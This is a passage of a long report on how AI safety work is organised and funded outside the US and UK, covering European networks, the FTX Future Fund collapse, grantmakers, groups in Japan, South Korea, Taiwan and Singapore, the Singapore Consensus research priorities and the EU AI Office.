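ENAIS launched in April 2023 with a volunteer board. Its founders included Gaspar and Walter Laurito, who later worked on the Prague study of AI–AI bias. They thought safety researchers in Europe knew too little about one another, and planned a directory, a map of local groups and help for independent researchers who needed funding or a formal employer. They expected to create at least one permanent post once they had money.

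The network did some of this on a small scale. By late 2024 it had a newsletter, a directory and a monthly call of about 25 minutes for people who run groups. It helped start AI Safety Dublin and a Dutch national network, tried to start a group in Brussels, and in 2025 launched Deep Dive, a course on AI policy. That October, when Gaspar left to run EA UK, ENAIS advertised for a part-time director to replace him. It called AI Safety Collab its flagship and said the programme had drawn thousands of participants so far. The three rounds in the German report total only 359, so the rest must come from rounds elsewhere or from a looser definition of participant.

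Marius Wenk of EA Switzerland, an organiser in Zurich, proposed building from local groups upwards. He would start with cities because people there can meet often and speak their own language. But he considers the national organisations the most important level, since each country has its own politics, universities and companies, and somebody has to put them in touch with one another. The European body would share resources, fund new groups and support people in countries with no national organisation.

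*A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* takes the Centre for Effective Altruism as its model, partly because the centre can pay for new groups where it thinks they will do most good. ENAIS could not do this, and Wenk attributes its small size to that lack of money and to the weakness of the national groups. This seems plausible, but it is hard to say whether the lack of money or the weak groups came first, since funders may not want to back a European body until it has strong members, and those members need funders too.

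Wenk first suggested that the network could begin under the name of one national organisation. A reader objected that this would be misleading, and Wenk agreed that a new name would help. He then proposed that national groups hold monthly calls with their neighbours and gradually include more groups. ENAIS had held monthly calls since at least November 2024 without becoming the network he wanted, so a lack of calls is probably not the obstacle.

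Since then, most of the growth has been local and national. Wenk helped organise a Zurich AI Safety Day with BlueDot Impact in September 2025, which drew more than 200 people. By March 2026 Zurich AI Safety had money to employ a full-time director for 14 months. The director's tasks include career advice and opportunities around the 2027 summit in Geneva. The follow-up to the Zurich day, Swiss AI Safety Days, is planned for 7 and 8 November 2026 at ETH Zurich, with a target of 300 participants.

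Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) went further and planned a Europe-wide event. In *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day*, SAIGE's funding appeal from the summer of 2026, the organiser expected about 230 researchers and policy specialists to attend and had support from BlueDot Impact and the Global Technology Risk Foundation. A national group was thus doing European work under its own name, much as Wenk had first imagined. The European body that would fund local groups is further off, as ENAIS could not afford to pay the discussion leaders for its winter 2026 course.

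## Who paid for work outside the hubs, before and after the FTX collapse of 2022

In 2022, a European or Australian group that wanted to pay someone to work on AI safety had few funders to apply to. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. The Long-Term Future Fund, which often received money from Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund made smaller grants. The FTX Future Fund launched that February with a great deal of money but had collapsed by November.

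### The FTX Future Fund

The new funder was the Future Fund, part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange. It planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year (Fortune, 2022). By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*), and by September it had awarded $160 million (Fortune, 2022).

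Small groups far from the hubs received little of this money, but it mattered a lot to them. The fund announced $820,000 for the Simon Institute in Geneva and $520,000, in two grants, for ALTER, an Israeli research and advocacy group. Olle Häggström, a mathematician in Gothenburg who writes about existential risk, was to get $380,000, and AI Safety Camp $290,000. The fund also announced smaller grants to AI Safety Support, an Australian charity that coached newcomers ($200,000), the French student network EffiSciences ($135,000), Good Ancestors in Australia ($75,000) and an effective altruism office in Zurich ($52,000). Grants to these eight recipients total about $2.5 million, less than 2% of what the fund had spent by June. Public records do not show how much each had received when the money stopped.

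FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff resigned the same day and said they would probably be unable to honour their commitments. People still waiting for payment lost their grants. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had started his course in October after being promised $158,000, and he left in February when he could not find other funding.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a filing. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month and threatened legal action, though it did not mention the Future Fund by name. It had two years to bring claims. Howcroft spoke to a lawyer who had heard from about a dozen worried grantees in Europe and the United States. None of those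 the lawyer had spoken to had received a formal demand by April.

AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors claimed it. The frozen money included a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the other two ran the next camp as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but could spend it only on stipends for participants.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley also set its FTX money aside and later returned it, less expenses, to the bankruptcy estate. In *Funding from FTX*, ARC called the decision straightforward because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap, but acknowledged that organisations with poorer fundraising prospects faced a harder choice.

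Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or community-building. It promised to consider the value of continuity but otherwise apply its usual standard, which it expected to raise. It did not plan to insure grantees against claims from FTX's creditors. A commenter argued that insurance might backfire, because suing a student with a rich guarantor would be more worthwhile than suing one with no money. AI Safety Camp applied in early 2023 for money to replace its frozen grant, but Open Philanthropy turned it down.

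### Where groups can ask for money

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made about $400 million in public AI safety grants in 2025, roughly 70% of the total from the field's main philanthropic funders. It finds most of its grantees through its own research but also runs open calls for specific kinds of work. Its grants outside the hubs vary widely in size. According to Longterm Wiki's *Condor Camp*, it gave $652,465 in January 2024 to a summer programme for Brazilian students that it had also supported the year before. AI Safety South Africa received $117,000 for general support, and BAISH, a group in Buenos Aires, received $12,500 from a fund for university organisers.

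Groups that do not fit one of Open Philanthropy's programmes have a harder time getting funding. The organisers of AI Safety Camp long put off applying because the programmes favoured university courses and schemes that select very promising young people, while the camp tries to admit as many people as it can. One organiser also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had hurt the camp's chances. He had heard that another organisation had to choose research topics the funder's staff liked, but this is second-hand.

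Individuals and new projects usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, where a small group of mostly part-time managers judged proposals. According to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each, and accepted 37% of all applications. The managers stepped down and closed the fund in 2026 because they believed donors had given out of trust in their judgement in particular. Its successor has a full-time team and, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typically makes grants of $10,000–150,000 and rarely more than $300,000.

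The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, and since 2026 also from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor. Several recommenders estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and software combines their estimates into proposed grants. Nearly all the grants are for general support, so groups can spend them on rent and salaries. The drawbacks are that the main round runs only once a year and takes months, and the money must go to a charity that can receive it.

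Manifund is a website where projects ask for money in public and anyone can pledge. It also gives budgets to "regrantors", individuals who make grants on their own judgement. In 2025 it distributed about $6 million through 234 grants, an average of roughly $26,000. Each project sets a minimum, and donors get their pledges back if the project doesn't reach it. In January 2024 AI Safety Camp's organisers had $7,000 in pledges from five people and needed another $21,000 to receive any of it.

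Smaller grants mostly pay for activities. BlueDot Impact, the London course provider, has paid for eight courses in Buenos Aires through its "rapid grants". BAISH lists $15,000 from BlueDot, $6,000 from Kairos, which supports student groups, and $27,000 from a new platform called grantmaking.ai. With Coefficient Giving's $12,500, the total is $60,500. The grant terms don't allow any of this money to be spent on salaries, so the directors used their own donations to hire a part-time operations lead and some community managers.

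Europe also has donors of its own. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026. Its main interests are misuse prevention, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, and its funding is not limited to Europeans. The Global Technology Risk Foundation backs KIRA and SAIGE's European event. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit with a policy team in Brussels, often publishes calls for proposals on set subjects, which suit a researcher with a matching project better than a group that needs money for running costs.

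Public funders usually specify more exactly what they are paying for. The EU's main research programme normally expects a consortium of organisations from at least three countries, which favours universities with staff to manage the paperwork. The winner of an EU AI Office tender must deliver the tests or analysis the Commission has ordered. Small groups have done better with other schemes, such as Erasmus+, which paid for some ML4Good camps. Governments also sometimes pay for work abroad. The British institute gave AI Safety South Africa $134,000 for research on evaluation methods, more than Open Philanthropy had given it in general support.

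### How much leaves the United States and Britain

The Survival and Flourishing Fund names each organisation it funds and the charity that receives the money, but not the place where the work happens. Its 2026 round lists 115 grants worth $54.1 million. Of these, 16 grants worth $6.2 million, or 11.5% of the money, went to groups outside the United States and the United Kingdom. This count uses each group's known base, or the location of the receiving charity where the base is unclear.

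Dutch organisations received $2.6 million of this, including $1.5 million for PauseAI's international body. The Czech Republic received $1.4 million, almost all of it for the Prague research group ACS. Singapore received $1.0 million and Australia $0.5 million, while Germany, Switzerland, France, Kenya and Estonia together received about $650,000. No grant went to a group recognisably based in India, Japan, South Korea or Latin America.

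About 17% of Tallinn's money went outside the United States and Britain, compared with 6.5% of Moskovitz's. Without PauseAI, the shares are about 14% and 5%, so it accounts for only part of the difference.

Counting by the receiving charity's address gives a lower figure of 10%, because some foreign groups receive their money through American charities. Adding six doubtful cases, including AI Safety Camp, whose participants are online and all over the world, brings the share to 14.5%. The list also marks $9 million separately, apparently as promises to match other donations. Including this money would change the share by less than one percentage point, but it makes a larger difference for some groups. The ILINA Program, a research programme in Kenya, has $121,000 outright and $459,000 in a marked sum, whereas all of its $369,000 in 2025 was outright.

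These figures describe one funder in one year, and some of its grants are for subjects other than AI. Coefficient Giving gives several times as much, so the share for the whole field could be different. Other databases are incomplete too. Bergal and colleagues note that 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grantees asked to stay out of its public reports. Any list of this kind would also count a person working remotely from abroad for a Berkeley organisation as American, and a Kenyan on a fellowship in London as British.

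### What different sums buy

AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer group that runs courses, asked donors on Manifund for between $500 and $5,000. Its founders had paid for everything until then. The upper figure is about a quarter of the cost of one place on the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town.

| Group | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety East Africa, minimum | $500 | Communication tools and administration |
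| AI Safety East Africa, maximum | $5,000 | Unfinished learner projects, small research grants, local workshops |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | $20,500 | One fellow for three months |
| BAISH, minimum | $27,000 | One and a half jobs in Buenos Aires for six months |
| AI Safety Camp, cheapest version | $58,000 | Two organisers for four months and software, with no stipends |
| KIRA, Berlin | €170,001–180,000 | A year's donations to a think tank with 2.25 full-time lobbying posts |

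A Cape Town fellow's stipend is about $9,400 for the three months, or 46% of the total cost per fellow. Accommodation is 10%, research managers 9% and travel 5%. The fellowship's fiscal sponsor, the charity that holds its money, takes 8%, or about $1,640. The organisers had funding for six fellows and room for nine more, who would have cost another $184,500. KIRA's donations for a year would have paid for about nine or ten fellows.

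Salaries explain much of the difference in cost between places. BAISH, in Buenos Aires, budgets $3,000 a month for a senior employee, while AI Safety Camp's organisers allowed themselves $7,000. The same donation can employ more than twice as many people at BAISH. East Africa's course costs even less because nobody is paid, but its founders say they cannot keep running it this way as the number of learners grows.

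### What makes the money hard to get

Few groups outside the hubs have a large donor in their own country. BAISH's four grants all came from abroad, as did the main grants to Australian organisations. The Future Fund helped to start Good Ancestors, and in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $532,000, nearly all of it from Moskovitz. Local donors would probably know local groups better, but they would first have to believe that AI safety is worth funding.

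Donors can usually give more easily to a charity in their own country, and a new group abroad may have no legal form at all, so many groups use a fiscal sponsor. The ILINA Program receives its grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity. When a donor pledged money to ILINA on Manifund, ILINA's founder, Cecil Abungu, had to ask how to get it sent to the sponsor. ACS received its 2025 grant through a Czech association and its 2026 grant through an American affiliate. Sponsors save a small team from setting up its own charity, but they cost money, as the Cape Town budget shows.

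Groups also bear a currency risk, because most grants are in dollars while rent and local wages are in pesos, rand or euros. If the dollar falls by 10% against the local currency after a grant arrives, a group must make up the difference or cut its plans. BAISH passes some of this risk on to its employees by setting their salaries in dollars.

Grants also tend to be short. AI Safety ANZ, which covers Australia and New Zealand, had two part-time leaders who together worked less than ten hours a week until a Long-Term Future Fund grant let one of them, Kyriacos, run it full-time from May 2024 to May 2025. About ten months into the grant, he was already arguing for another. BAISH's request covers only six months, which makes it hard to persuade an experienced person to leave another job.

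The greater danger is that donors follow one another. AI Safety Support in Australia ran out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. In comments under the closing announcement, the person who ran it describes meeting a donor who could have funded it for a whole year but hesitated, assuming that the fund had not decided because it had doubts about the charity. In fact the fund was short of money. The applicant learned this only days after announcing the closure, and thought that telling applicants would have helped them a great deal. The same person later started Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor that now receives AI Safety Camp's grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

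Part of the problem was that the funders were less separate than they looked. The chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund for effective altruism projects had both joined Open Philanthropy's staff. EA Funds and Open Philanthropy later agreed to separate, and the two chairs prepared to step down. Since then, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which used to distribute mostly Tallinn's money, has become less separate. Moskovitz provided 54% of its grants in 2026, so applicants turned down by Coefficient Giving, which he also funds, may now find themselves applying for the same donor's money there.

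Funders have reasons for refusing that have little to do with distance. Oliver Habryka, who assessed AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, was unexcited by almost all its research directions and project leaders. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, then recommended against any grant. He thought well of the earlier camps but judged the later ones by their plans, which he found much weaker. One commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had some good reason to refuse. Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, a former camp participant who had given the camp €5,000, replied that he had not been very impressed by the funders' competence.

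Their disagreement depends on whether only the very best newcomers matter. If so, a donor should pay for MATS, which one of the camp's organisers guessed costs about $50,000 per participant. If good researchers also come from among the people MATS rejects, the camp is a bargain at $600–3,000 each. One former participant thought that even somebody 80% convinced that only top talent matters should consider the camp worth running, because it costs so little.

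Distance makes it harder to tell which applicants are good. Suppose a grantmaker spends two days, at $500 a day, checking references and talking to an applicant. That would cost $1,000, which is twice AI Safety East Africa's minimum request but only a thousandth of a $1 million grant. Funders can save that time by relying on people they know, but an applicant in Nairobi or Buenos Aires is less likely to have met any of those people. Abungu had the advantage that one backer of the ILINA Program already knew the founder's work and explained his pledge as "betting on the founder". The appeal was still $79,950 short of its target.

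Funders have responded mainly by making small grants faster and accepting that some will fail. EA Funds says the Transformative AI Fund will do both, because it expects a great deal of philanthropic money to arrive and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, will use the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method with a shorter application and four rounds a year. Its first decisions are due on 23 October 2026.

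## Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, 2022–2026

The philanthropies that fund AI safety in Berkeley give little to East Asia, and most of that goes to Singapore, as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. In Japan and South Korea, universities, public research bodies and a few companies fund most of the work, so it follows what professors and companies already find interesting. The work in Tokyo also depended for a year on one organiser's savings.

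### Japan

Some Japanese scholars had thought about advanced AI for years before anyone set up an organisation to make it safe. In 2018, Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN, the national research institute, wrote about scenarios for the future of machine intelligence. He also developed a robot that worked out for itself how best to turn stem cells into retinal cells. The people in his circle who want to make AI safe are also trying to build it. When Takahashi (2024) described Japan's safety ecosystem to a forum on AI governance, his affiliations included RIKEN, Keio University, the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which hopes to build AI modelled on the brain.

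In 2023 the London safety company Conjecture and the Tokyo company Araya ran a two-day conference to interest Japanese researchers in alignment. They wanted only 30 to 40 people, according to Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*. *Event details* lists Hiroshi Yamakawa on "digital sapience" and Ryota Kanai, Araya's founder, on consciousness and intelligence. The foreign speakers included Jan Kulveit of the Prague research group.

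This interest in what kind of mind an AI might have has continued. On 1 January 2026 ALIGN set up an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which grew out of a manifesto published in June 2025. The chapter's central idea is that people and AI systems should live together and protect each other's well-being, and that this is the best way to avoid catastrophe. Safety researchers in London or Berkeley more often start by asking how to keep control of a system that might not wish people well. ALIGN lists Yamakawa and the company Bitgrit as the chapter's first supporters.

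AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023 as a volunteer-run weekly reading group in Shibuya and met 47 times in its first year. Its founder paid for everything, having put off looking for funding because of visa problems. The founder later tried to recover some of the money on Manifund by selling an "impact certificate", which lets donors pay for good work already done. In that appeal, AI Safety Tokyo said its highest hope was to become the hub for Asia, finding talented people and sending them wherever they could do the most good.

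The group now meets once a month and expects no technical background. Its discussions are in English, and AI Safety Tokyo's *勉強会しませんか* (roughly, "Won't you join our study group?") directs people to ALIGN if they would rather talk in Japanese. The directory *In-person AI safety communities* still rated the group "very active" in 2026.

The group's most ambitious project was a conference, Technical AI Safety (TAIS). The first, in April 2024, lasted two days and had 18 talks. The organisers wanted, among other things, to show researchers new to the field how people do safety research, and to create an event that specialists would plan their year around. They judged from an audience survey that they had met all their goals except the last, which it was too early to assess.

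They also wanted to show foreigners what Japan was good at, such as artificial life, research on consciousness and singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn invented by Sumio Watanabe, who is Japanese. AI Safety Tokyo's Japanese announcement used a name closer to "solo learning theory" instead of the theory's standard Japanese name.

The second conference was held on one afternoon in April 2025 in a Tokyo skyscraper and had 169 attendees, according to TAIS. In the call for papers, AI Safety Tokyo said the conference was meant to build safety research capacity in Japan. For its third edition, on 14 May 2026, Japan's best-known safety conference moved to Oxford, one of the places it was meant to complement. TAIS named the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Noeon Research as partners and MATS as sponsor.

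Noeon Research, a Tokyo company, had backed the conference from the start. It is trying to build general AI with an unusual architecture that it thinks will be easier to interpret and align than today's neural networks. Both hosts of the 2025 conference worked there. Reaktor Japan, a technology consultancy, also sponsored the first conference, and effective altruists in Japan translated for it. Because the conference relied on one company and a few of its employees, it could move if they did.

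Universities offer a more permanent base for this work. Tohoku University's *Society and AI Research Division* lists alignment and safety research, with Japanese and foreign partners, as part of its work. The Japanese text writes the English words "alignment" and "safety" in Japanese characters, so specialists do use the international terms. The division says it is interested in rules for a society where AI is everywhere. A University of Tokyo laboratory that studies economic security announced *Building AI Readiness* (2026), a symposium on safety, talent and international cooperation, so universities can also take up the subject through an interest in national competitiveness.

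A newcomer in Japan can start at either study group, but neither hires. The usual next step is a doctorate or a post in a university or public laboratory. The state institute helps mainly as a customer and partner of these laboratories, since Japan AISI (2026) lists RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics among its related organisations. Someone who wants to work for a safety non-profit will probably have to go abroad, as AI Safety Tokyo's founder expected.

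Language narrows the choice further. The Japanese poster who asked *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan* on LessWrong needed machine translation to thank people for their answers. One person replied in Japanese, calling for more discussion of alignment in that language. Nearly a year and a half later, the poster pointed to new bodies in government, industry and academia. That is quick progress, though new institutions do not by themselves create many jobs for newcomers.

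### South Korea

South Korean civil society took up AI safety when the government hosted the second global summit in May 2024. Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, published a joint comment the day before the summit opened (Minbyun, 2024). The signatories welcomed the growing awareness of AI's dangers and, in the comment's title, called on South Korea and other governments to write robust international rules to protect people's safety and human rights.

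Such groups treat safety as a matter of rights and power. The Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, brought Korean academics, artists and campaigners together for a workshop on "Ethics, Power, Responsibility". Choi's *Shaping AI* lists the head of the Digital Justice Network, a Korean campaign group, among the speakers. PauseAI in the Netherlands, by contrast, wants to stop the most advanced models because they might escape control.

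South Korean academics know the term "AI safety", but it came from abroad. Kilnam Chon, a computer scientist at KAIST, a leading technical university, began his introductory slides on AI safety in late 2024 with the work of the Future of Life Institute in America and a list of international meetings. He put "Safety" in brackets in the name of the Seoul summit because the official name had dropped it.

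South Korea's state AI safety institute opened in November 2024 to bring together companies, universities and research bodies, according to The Korea Times (2024). In Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, its director promised to help Korean firms reduce risks that hurt their competitiveness abroad. The heads of KAIST's AI research institute and of a centre for AI reliability at Seoul National University attended the opening. Korean laboratories that do safety work may use the word "reliability" in their names.

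Foreign safety researchers came in large numbers only when ICML, a big machine-learning conference, took place in Seoul in July 2026. FAR.AI, a Berkeley non-profit, held a one-day workshop alongside it for nearly 200 people. Its summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes talks by people from American, European and Chinese institutions, including one by Maksym Andriushchenko from Tübingen on *PostTrainBench*. The only speaker it names from a Korean institution is Myuhng-Joo Kim, the director of the state institute.

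Kim explained that the Korean law behind his institute defines safety as protecting citizens from AI risks and preserving trust in an AI society. He therefore objected to using computing power alone to decide which models must undergo a safety evaluation. Training compute is easy to measure, but a small specialised model can do real harm, and an ordinary one becomes riskier when somebody gives it tools. He wanted the criteria to also include what a system can do, how independently it acts, how widely people use it and how sensitive its field is.

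Foreign governments pay for some of this exchange. In May 2026 the British Embassy in Seoul hosted a discussion of the International AI Safety Report, which the state think tank KDI helped to organise (KDI, *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held*, 2026). Such one-day events introduce Korean researchers to people in the field, but a Korean student who wants a job is still most likely to enter the field through a graduate laboratory in machine learning or security, followed by the institute or a company.

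### Taiwan

Taiwan has one of the world's most experienced communities working against online disinformation. Its members rarely call this work AI safety, and much of it predates chatbots. Volunteers from the civic-technology movement g0v built Cofacts, a service on the messaging app LINE. When a user forwards a suspicious message that volunteers have already checked, the service sends back their reply. Journalists at the Taiwan FactCheck Center do similar work, and Doublethink Lab studies Chinese influence campaigns. Taiwan AI Labs, a private research organisation, uses AI to look for coordinated accounts.

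AI-generated audio and video made the problem worse. During the January 2024 presidential election, a fake recording circulated of Foxconn founder Terry Gou, who had dropped out of the race, endorsing another candidate. These groups worry far more about a hostile state using AI to interfere in an election than about a system escaping its developers' control.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs opened an AI evaluation centre in December 2023, which gave Taiwanese laboratories a reason to work on testing language models. The ministry had earlier worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, on "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary citizens discuss how AI ought to behave. The assemblies come closest to what people in the Bay Area and London mean by alignment, although they are about whose wishes a model should follow rather than how to make it follow them.

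A newcomer with skills in data analysis, journalism or Chinese-language testing therefore has places to apply in Taiwan, but few of them offer research on advanced AI. Taiwan's international links are also weaker. Chon's slides list countries with AI safety institutes, and Taiwan is not among them. No contributor to either edition of the Singapore Consensus, the region's main joint document on safety research, gave a Taiwanese affiliation. This may be partly because Taiwan is excluded from most intergovernmental bodies, and partly because its specialists use another name for their work.

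### Singapore

Singapore's government has a commercial reason to want safety researchers. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026), the minister for digital development told researchers that the country could not outspend the biggest investors in AI, so it would compete by offering an environment that companies and citizens trust. She put trust first among her concerns, because scams and fakes make people doubt what they see, and then listed cyberattacks, jobs and dependence on a few foreign companies. She mentioned loss of control only briefly, under cybersecurity.

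Much of the money is public. Singapore's National Research Foundation gave $50 million to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which also does AI safety research, according to the state institute's website. Even if that figure is in Singapore dollars, it is more than thirty times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to the country in 2026, though the centre works on many kinds of trust technology.

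Public policy may also create jobs in testing. In 2025 the government began a pilot that paired testing companies with organisations that use generative AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* (2025). In her speech Teo announced a programme to accredit such testers, because businesses had asked her ministry whom they could trust. This testing is closer to product assurance than to research on the most dangerous models, but it lets engineers get paid to find faults in AI systems.

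The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) serves people who follow the international field more closely. It offers shared desks, events and a community, and 112 people went to its launch party. The members who gave talks there worked for Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research and The Future Society, none of them Singaporean. They already lived in Singapore and needed a shared place to work. SASH later ran an evening event, *AI Safety Meet-Up Singapore*, with the London course provider BlueDot Impact. It drew 91 people, including some who had taken BlueDot's courses.

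In September 2026 SASH began a paid residential fellowship, which runs from 21 September to 4 December. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* lists a stipend of S$5,000 a month, free housing and travel, and up to US$30,000 of computing for each project. Mentors come from Oxford, FAR.AI, the National University of Singapore, and Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China, a mix few fellowships in Berkeley or London could match. Applicants need a record of strong technical work, so a beginner would do better to start with a course and the meet-ups.

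Teo said SASH was also working with the United Nations Development Programme and her government's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), to connect the scientists' discussions with UN talks on AI governance. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that works on AI governance across the region, sent a contributor to the same meeting.

### The Singapore Consensus

The meeting was the second to produce a Singapore Consensus, a list of research problems that scientists from rival countries agree are important. The first, on 26 April 2025, had more than 100 participants from 11 countries. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight academics drafted the first list from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google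 DeepMind and the British institute. The committee sent the draft to everyone who was coming, then revised it several times in response to comments made in writing and at the meeting.

The document lists contributors rather than signatories, among them employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several state institutes, with a note that their views are their own. A person's name on the list therefore does not commit their employer or show that the person agreed with every item. This probably made it easier for American and Chinese researchers to appear together, and it also means that no company has promised to do any of the research.

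The 2025 edition sorts technical research into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests of dangerous abilities, and secure arrangements that let outsiders examine a model without being able to steal it.
- Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. Song and colleagues separate validation ("did I build the right system?") from verification ("did I build the system right?"). A chatbot can follow its specification perfectly and still harm people if the specification was bad.
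- Control covers monitoring a system after release and stepping in when it misbehaves.

These areas overlap because engineers can choose where one system ends and another begins. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of the design if they count it as part of the product, and an outside control if they count only the language model.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, after a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. Societal resilience means preparing banks, hospitals and other institutions for the failures that prevention misses. The first edition treated it as a small part of control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because misuse had grown and people can download some powerful models and remove their safeguards. They estimated that these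 downloadable models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

The new edition is also more specific about what is missing in each field. For biological weapons, it calls for better measurements of how much a model helps an attacker, and for worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders. For sexual images of children, it describes the science as fairly mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires and ensuring that people can interrupt it. The report says that knowledge of how to manage many agents at once is still limited.

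The argument for rivals to cooperate on AI safety research is an analogy with aviation. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, since a crash frightens passengers away from both. The Consensus calls such subjects "areas of mutual interest". The analogy works well for tests and incident reports, but less well for methods that make a model both safer and more useful, which a company may prefer to keep to itself. Both editions exclude policy research, so participants did not have to agree on who should regulate AI, which is probably the harder question.

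The list's effect on researchers' work is uncertain. A year after the first edition, Teo was "encouraged by offers of funding" for the projects it proposed, and hoped they would turn dialogue into action.

Singapore has become a meeting place for researchers from Chinese and North American institutions. Of the 14 members of the second edition's steering committee, five worked for Chinese institutions, four for American, three for Singaporean and two for a Canadian one. None came from Japan or South Korea. In both years, all the contributors from those two countries worked for their state institutes, so neither list included anyone from ALIGN, AI Safety Tokyo or the Korean campaign groups.

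### Why foreign organisations go to Singapore

FAR.AI opened its first office outside the United States in Singapore on 30 July 2026, 24 days after its workshop in Seoul. In a press release, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), the organisation said it chose the country for its strong public institutions and its ability to bring government, universities and industry together. The release includes praise from government agencies and is flattering to both sides, but it also describes work with IMDA to test how persuasive chatbots are and how this might affect vulnerable users. FAR.AI had already written with the country's cybersecurity agency about the security of AI agents.

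Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, wrote a report on the state of AI safety in Singapore, *AI Governance in Singapore*, and presented it at an event supported by SASH. Its staff also included a steering committee member, one of the three lead writers and part of the secretariat for the 2026 Consensus. A Chinese organisation would find it hard to play that part at a meeting in Washington, and many American researchers would hesitate to attend one in Beijing. *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) describes the country as having quietly made itself a neutral hub. Singapore's officials also work in English, so a researcher from Berkeley can talk to them and read the rules without a translator.

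Japan offers foreign organisations less of this, and its AI safety scene rests on scholars such as Takahashi and Yamakawa and on foreigners who already live in Tokyo. Foreign companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices in Japan largely for its customers. Singapore has few customers, which is partly why its government courts researchers.

The contrast between Singapore and Japan is weaker than it looks, though. Singapore's scholars matter as much as Japan's. At least 12 contributors to the 2026 Consensus, including two steering committee members, worked at four local universities. Foreign organisations also came to Singapore partly through people already living there. FAR.AI came at the government's invitation, but it had someone at SASH's launch party well before it had an office. Japan attracted foreigners too, though they came for a day or two or joined by video. Conjecture helped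 to run a conference in Tokyo in 2023, and foreign researchers regularly speak at ALIGN's online seminars.

Singapore seems to attract more AI safety work than Tokyo because it offers foreign organisations more. A foreign non-profit there can get a desk at SASH, a joint project with a government agency and an invitation to a meeting with both Chinese and American laboratories. Tokyo had only the volunteers' conference to offer, and no public agency had taken responsibility for keeping it there. Effective altruists had argued for a Singapore hub before SASH existed, partly because people kept out by American or British immigration rules could work there. It is still unclear how many such people Singapore will employ. The evidence that Singapore attracts this work so far consists of two organisations, one shared office and a first class of fellows who have not yet finished.

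## Brussels and the EU AI Office, 2023–2026

Brussels attracts AI safety researchers mainly because of the EU AI Act, which makes companies that offer advanced AI models in the European Union answer to officials there. The European Commission's 2021 draft, written before ChatGPT existed, had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added them in 2023, over the objections of governments that wanted to spare companies such as France's Mistral. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission set up the AI Office that year to carry it out.

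The Office needs people who can judge whether a company has tested its model properly. In the summer of 2026, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications from specialists in interpretability, alignment, attacks on safeguards and loss of control. It also invited lawyers, paralegals and people to keep investigations on schedule. A European lawyer can therefore work on the risks of advanced AI without joining a company or depending on grants, which is still unusual in this field.

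### The rules and the Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has had to write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from intruders.

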